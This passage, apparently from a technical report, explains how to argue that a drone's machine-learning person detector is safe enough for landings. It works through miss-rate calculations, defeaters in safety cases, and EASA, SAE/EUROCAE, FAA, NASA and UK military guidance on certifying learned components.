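The limit of one failure in 20,000 encounters allows 5 per 100,000, so the detector passes. If rain accounted for 5% of encounters instead of 1%, with clear weather falling to 86%, the total would rise to about 6.8 per 100,000 and the detector would fail.

Separating the situations from the detector's errors also saves work if the developers replace the detector. They have to measure the new detector's failure rates, but they can keep the analysis of how the aircraft moves and when it can still abort.

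At its lowest level, ISCaP breaks each sequence of errors down into errors in single images, which testers can measure. The reliability of this step depends on its assumptions about how misses cluster, as the earlier example of the stopped vehicle showed.

### A tidy argument with weak evidence

The main objection to safety cases is that a tidy argument can rest on weak evidence. *The missing link* finds this problem in published templates for automated vehicles. One template, from Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), includes sample claims that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

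A safety framework from Aurora, which develops self-driving vehicles, has a different weakness. One of its most detailed claims is that the engineering process "is appropriate for safety critical design", but this gives no information about how often the vehicle misses a pedestrian.

*The missing link* responds by adopting the computer scientist John Rushby's proposal that each step inside the argument should follow logically from the claims below it. Generalising from limited evidence then happens only at the bottom. A reviewer then knows where to look for weaknesses, but the evidence is no stronger. The landing case already has this form, with the doubtful claim about the test encounters at the bottom.

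Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues propose recording doubts about a safety case's claims in the case itself. They call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence may not support it. To find defeaters, a team can try to build a counter-case, an argument that the claim is wrong, and can also look for unaddressed hazards, gaps in the tests, and personal bias.

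In the landing case, "nobody tested crouching people" is an undercutting defeater. The engineers can answer it by staging 500 encounters with crouching people. If the detector misses 50 of them, that result is a rebutting defeater, and the engineers must improve the detector or restrict its use. Including defeaters in a safety case makes a known weakness harder to hide. But it works only for doubts that somebody raises, and in the example nobody had thought of crouching people. Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops with outside experts to look for defeaters, which makes such an oversight less likely.

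They also suggest attaching a level of confidence to each claim and lowering it for every remaining doubt. They concede that how to calculate the combined confidence is "very much a research topic". In many cases, engineers would instead deal with the doubts until they judge them no longer significant, and describe their confidence in words such as "adequate".

Suppose the assessors are 90% sure that the landing tests resemble real encounters, and that if they are wrong, the miss rate is one in 1,000, as in the example of the crouching people. The 10% chance of being wrong then adds one in 10,000 to the expected miss rate, which is twice the detector's limit. Being 90% sure can sound reassuring, but it isn't enough here, and the 90% is itself an unmeasured judgement. The calculation is most useful for identifying which claim the engineers should spend their next month testing.

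### Can a safety case succeed if misses stay unexplained?

A safety case can succeed even if nobody knows why the detector missed a particular person. The landing case depends on how often, and in what conditions, the detector misses people. Neither ISCaP's formula nor the zero-failure formula includes the cause of a miss.

*Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2025), guidance on higher-risk drones from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), already allows ordinary systems to be approved with some problems unsolved. The applicant must assess the effect of these problems on safety and show that it is acceptable. For a detector that has missed a person, this means showing how often a similar miss is likely to happen again.

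Suppose the landing detector misses one person during the tests, someone in a yellow raincoat on wet concrete. That one miss raises the number of encounters needed to support the limit from 60,000 to about 95,000. The engineers also have to find out whether the miss was isolated or part of a pattern, so they stage 300 more encounters with people in raincoats on wet concrete.

If the detector finds all 300 people, the engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100 in such encounters. If these make up one in 1,000 of all encounters, they add at most one miss per 100,000 encounters, well within the limit of 5. If the detector misses 60 of the 300, the engineers can prohibit landings on wet pads. They don't need to know why the network gave the first person a low score in either case.

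Engineers still need to know which encounters count as similar to the one where the classifier missed a person. The raincoat, the wet ground, a reflection or the person's posture might have caused the miss. If the cause was a reflection that appears only when the sun is low, 300 encounters at noon would wrongly suggest that the miss was isolated. A safety case therefore doesn't have to explain each miss fully, but it must explain enough to define the conditions in which misses are common. If engineers can't find any such conditions, they have to rely on a very low overall miss rate and on tests that closely resemble actual use.

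### What EASA asks of machine learning

EASA certifies aircraft in the European Union and is developing requirements for AI in stages. It classifies AI systems by the role of the human user (EASA, 2026). Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no human intervention.

A detector that marks search photographs for an analyst seems to fit Level 1, and the German air-taxi concept, in which a pilot watches the landing, seems to fit Level 2. A delivery drone that checks its own pad with nobody watching would fit Level 3. EASA anticipates this kind of use, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists obstacle detection on a delivery pad among the uses of AI in drones.

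**Concept Paper Issue 02** (March 2024) covers Levels 1 and 2. It isn't binding. EASA states that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it doesn't guarantee approval. It can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to it in the formal questions it raises during certification.

The concept paper calls for learning assurance, which extends the planned development process for ordinary software to data and training. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), applicants must give quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its development data. They must also verify the network against its requirements and show, with more than sample testing, that it behaves stably throughout its operational design domain, including in rare cases.

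The concept paper's requirements for operating conditions are especially strict. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), applicants must show that their data represent the operational design domain and that their checks leave no safety gaps in it. EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into small cells and checking how much data there is and how stable the network is in each. But the number of cells grows as quickly as the number of test combinations in the earlier example, and posture and clothing have no natural scale to divide.

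Developers also have to define the operational design domain before they can divide it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that this domain is central to learning assurance but that developers have no further guidance on how to define it. Two companies could therefore define different domains for the same landing detector, one with wet pads and one without, and their miss rates wouldn't be comparable.

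In its September paper, EASA asks how the applicant has verified that a model does its job "at an appropriate level of performance", and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. The paper contains no general limit on miss rates, so the acceptable rate would depend on what the aircraft does, as in the landing case.

The same paper asks for explanatory information that lets users, organisations and authorities understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, in a form that suits the situation. It doesn't ask developers to explain every miss. A developer could meet much of the request by stating that the detector is unreliable at dusk, without knowing which part of the network causes the problem.

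According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance also says that a learned system must build and monitor its own representation of the situation, but how to provide evidence of this for neural networks remains an open problem. The paper proposes, as a minimum test, showing that the network separates content from style, roughly what is in the scene from how it looks. It trains a network to locate points on a runway, breaks the network's internal values down into components that people can interpret, and examines whether the predictions rely mainly on the components that carry content.

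A similar test for a person detector might show that it responds to people rather than to the colour of the pad. This would be evidence about how the detector generally works, and it could expose a network that relies on the wrong features.

EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. It adds further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and Level 3, which includes operations with no human present. It therefore matters most for a delivery drone that checks its own pad. It is a proposed issue of a guidance document, so it isn't binding either.

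**NPA 2025-07** is the step towards formal requirements. A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft that EASA consults on before making a decision. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* lists the publication date as 10 November 2025. EASA describes the notice as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but the specifications are still proposals.

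EASA's first AI notice covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the notice's requirements as independent of any particular technology, so a fixed miss rate for person detectors would not belong in it. AINonline also reported that EASA would issue a second notice in 2026. EASA's conference paper that September mentioned only the first.

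### Limits for higher-risk drones

EASA's final guidance on Light-UAS.2510, issued in February 2025, contains numerical limits. It describes an accepted way for drones to meet a safety requirement if their operations fall into SAIL V or SAIL VI, the two highest of six risk classes. An applicant who doesn't follow it has to satisfy EASA in some other way. The table gives the highest acceptable average probability per flight hour.

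| Severity of the failure | SAIL V | SAIL VI |
|---|---|---|
| Major (a significant reduction in safety margins) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hazardous (for example, loss of the drone without expected deaths) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Catastrophic (one or more expected deaths) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |

The guidance explicitly excludes AI and machine learning, which "may require particular compliance demonstration", and advises applicants who plan to use them to contact EASA early. A drone maker therefore can't show compliance just by entering a detector's miss rate in a fault tree and comparing the result with the table.

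The limits still indicate how safe EASA expects the rest of such a drone to be. Suppose each flight lasts half an hour and ends in one landing, and that hitting a person would probably kill them. The SAIL V limit then allows one such accident in 20 million landings, while the landing case above allows one in a million. If someone is on the pad in one landing out of 100, meeting the SAIL V limit means the aircraft can fail to abort in at most one encounter in 200,000. Even if only the detector could fail, testers would need about 600,000 encounters without a miss to show this, which would take more than 160 years at ten a day.

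Testing a single detector is not a practical way to show that it meets a limit of this size. EASA's guidance also has the same rule on single failures as the FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes, so a detector couldn't be the only protection for people on the pad.

It also tells designers to avoid latent failures, those that go unnoticed when they occur, if they could be catastrophic when combined with another failure or event. Missing a person closely resembles such a failure, because the detector gives no sign of the miss and the harm depends on someone being there.

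Controlling the landing area can ease the requirement more than improving the detector. If the operator can ensure that the area is free of uninvolved people, EASA may classify a crash during take-off or landing as hazardous instead of catastrophic. This change makes the acceptable probability of such a crash 100 times as high in both risk classes. The operator would then have to show that its fences and procedures keep people out.

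### A draft standard and a limit on its use

SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their 2025 presentation on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, reports about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Publication alone wouldn't make it binding, but regulators can recognise such standards as a way to comply, as EASA's drone guidance does with older ones.

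The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Most person detectors are models of this kind. The draft describes safety in machine learning as a matter of "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", and a limit on missed detections fits that description. The draft does not set the limit, which is left to each system's requirements.

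According to the presentation, humans can't directly understand the design of a learned model or trace its details back to what it is supposed to do. The draft addresses this through a controlled development process with requirements for performance and data. Its first edition doesn't cover human factors, so it wouldn't settle what a pilot needs to know about the detector's weaknesses.

A more serious restriction for landing is that the draft can't be used for anything that needs a development assurance level above C, on a scale from A, the most rigorous, to E. EASA's drone guidance assigns level B to functions whose failure would be catastrophic. If missing a person on the pad counts as catastrophic, the draft standard doesn't cover a detector that is the only safeguard against the accident.

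Dividing the responsibility for detecting people may bring the detector back within the limits of EASA's guidance. The guidance allows lower assurance levels when a catastrophe requires more than one part of the system to fail, as long as at least two of those parts have level C or higher. A detector developed to level C could then work with a separate check, such as a laser scanner that looks for anything raised above the pad. The designers would have to show that the two are independent, so they would again have to consider the people whom both might miss.

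### The United States and the British military

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance for the future certification of AI systems, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. SAE International and EUROCAE presented their draft standard at an FAA meeting in August 2025, but the presentation did not make it FAA policy.

A 2024 NASA report identifies evidence for assuring learned components in aircraft and makes preliminary suggestions for a certification process. Like the draft standard, it concentrates on networks that stop learning before they enter service.

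The UK's Military Aviation Authority comes closest to asking for a miss rate. In a 2025 notice, it says that performance targets for AI components must be clearly defined for the operating context, and that developers must demonstrate them with confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces an existing method, including human decision-making, developers must also consider whether that method's performance targets are still acceptable. If the targets are acceptable, it may be appropriate to show that the AI is at least equivalent overall. Showing this for a landing pad that a human observer used to check would first require measuring how often the observer missed a person.
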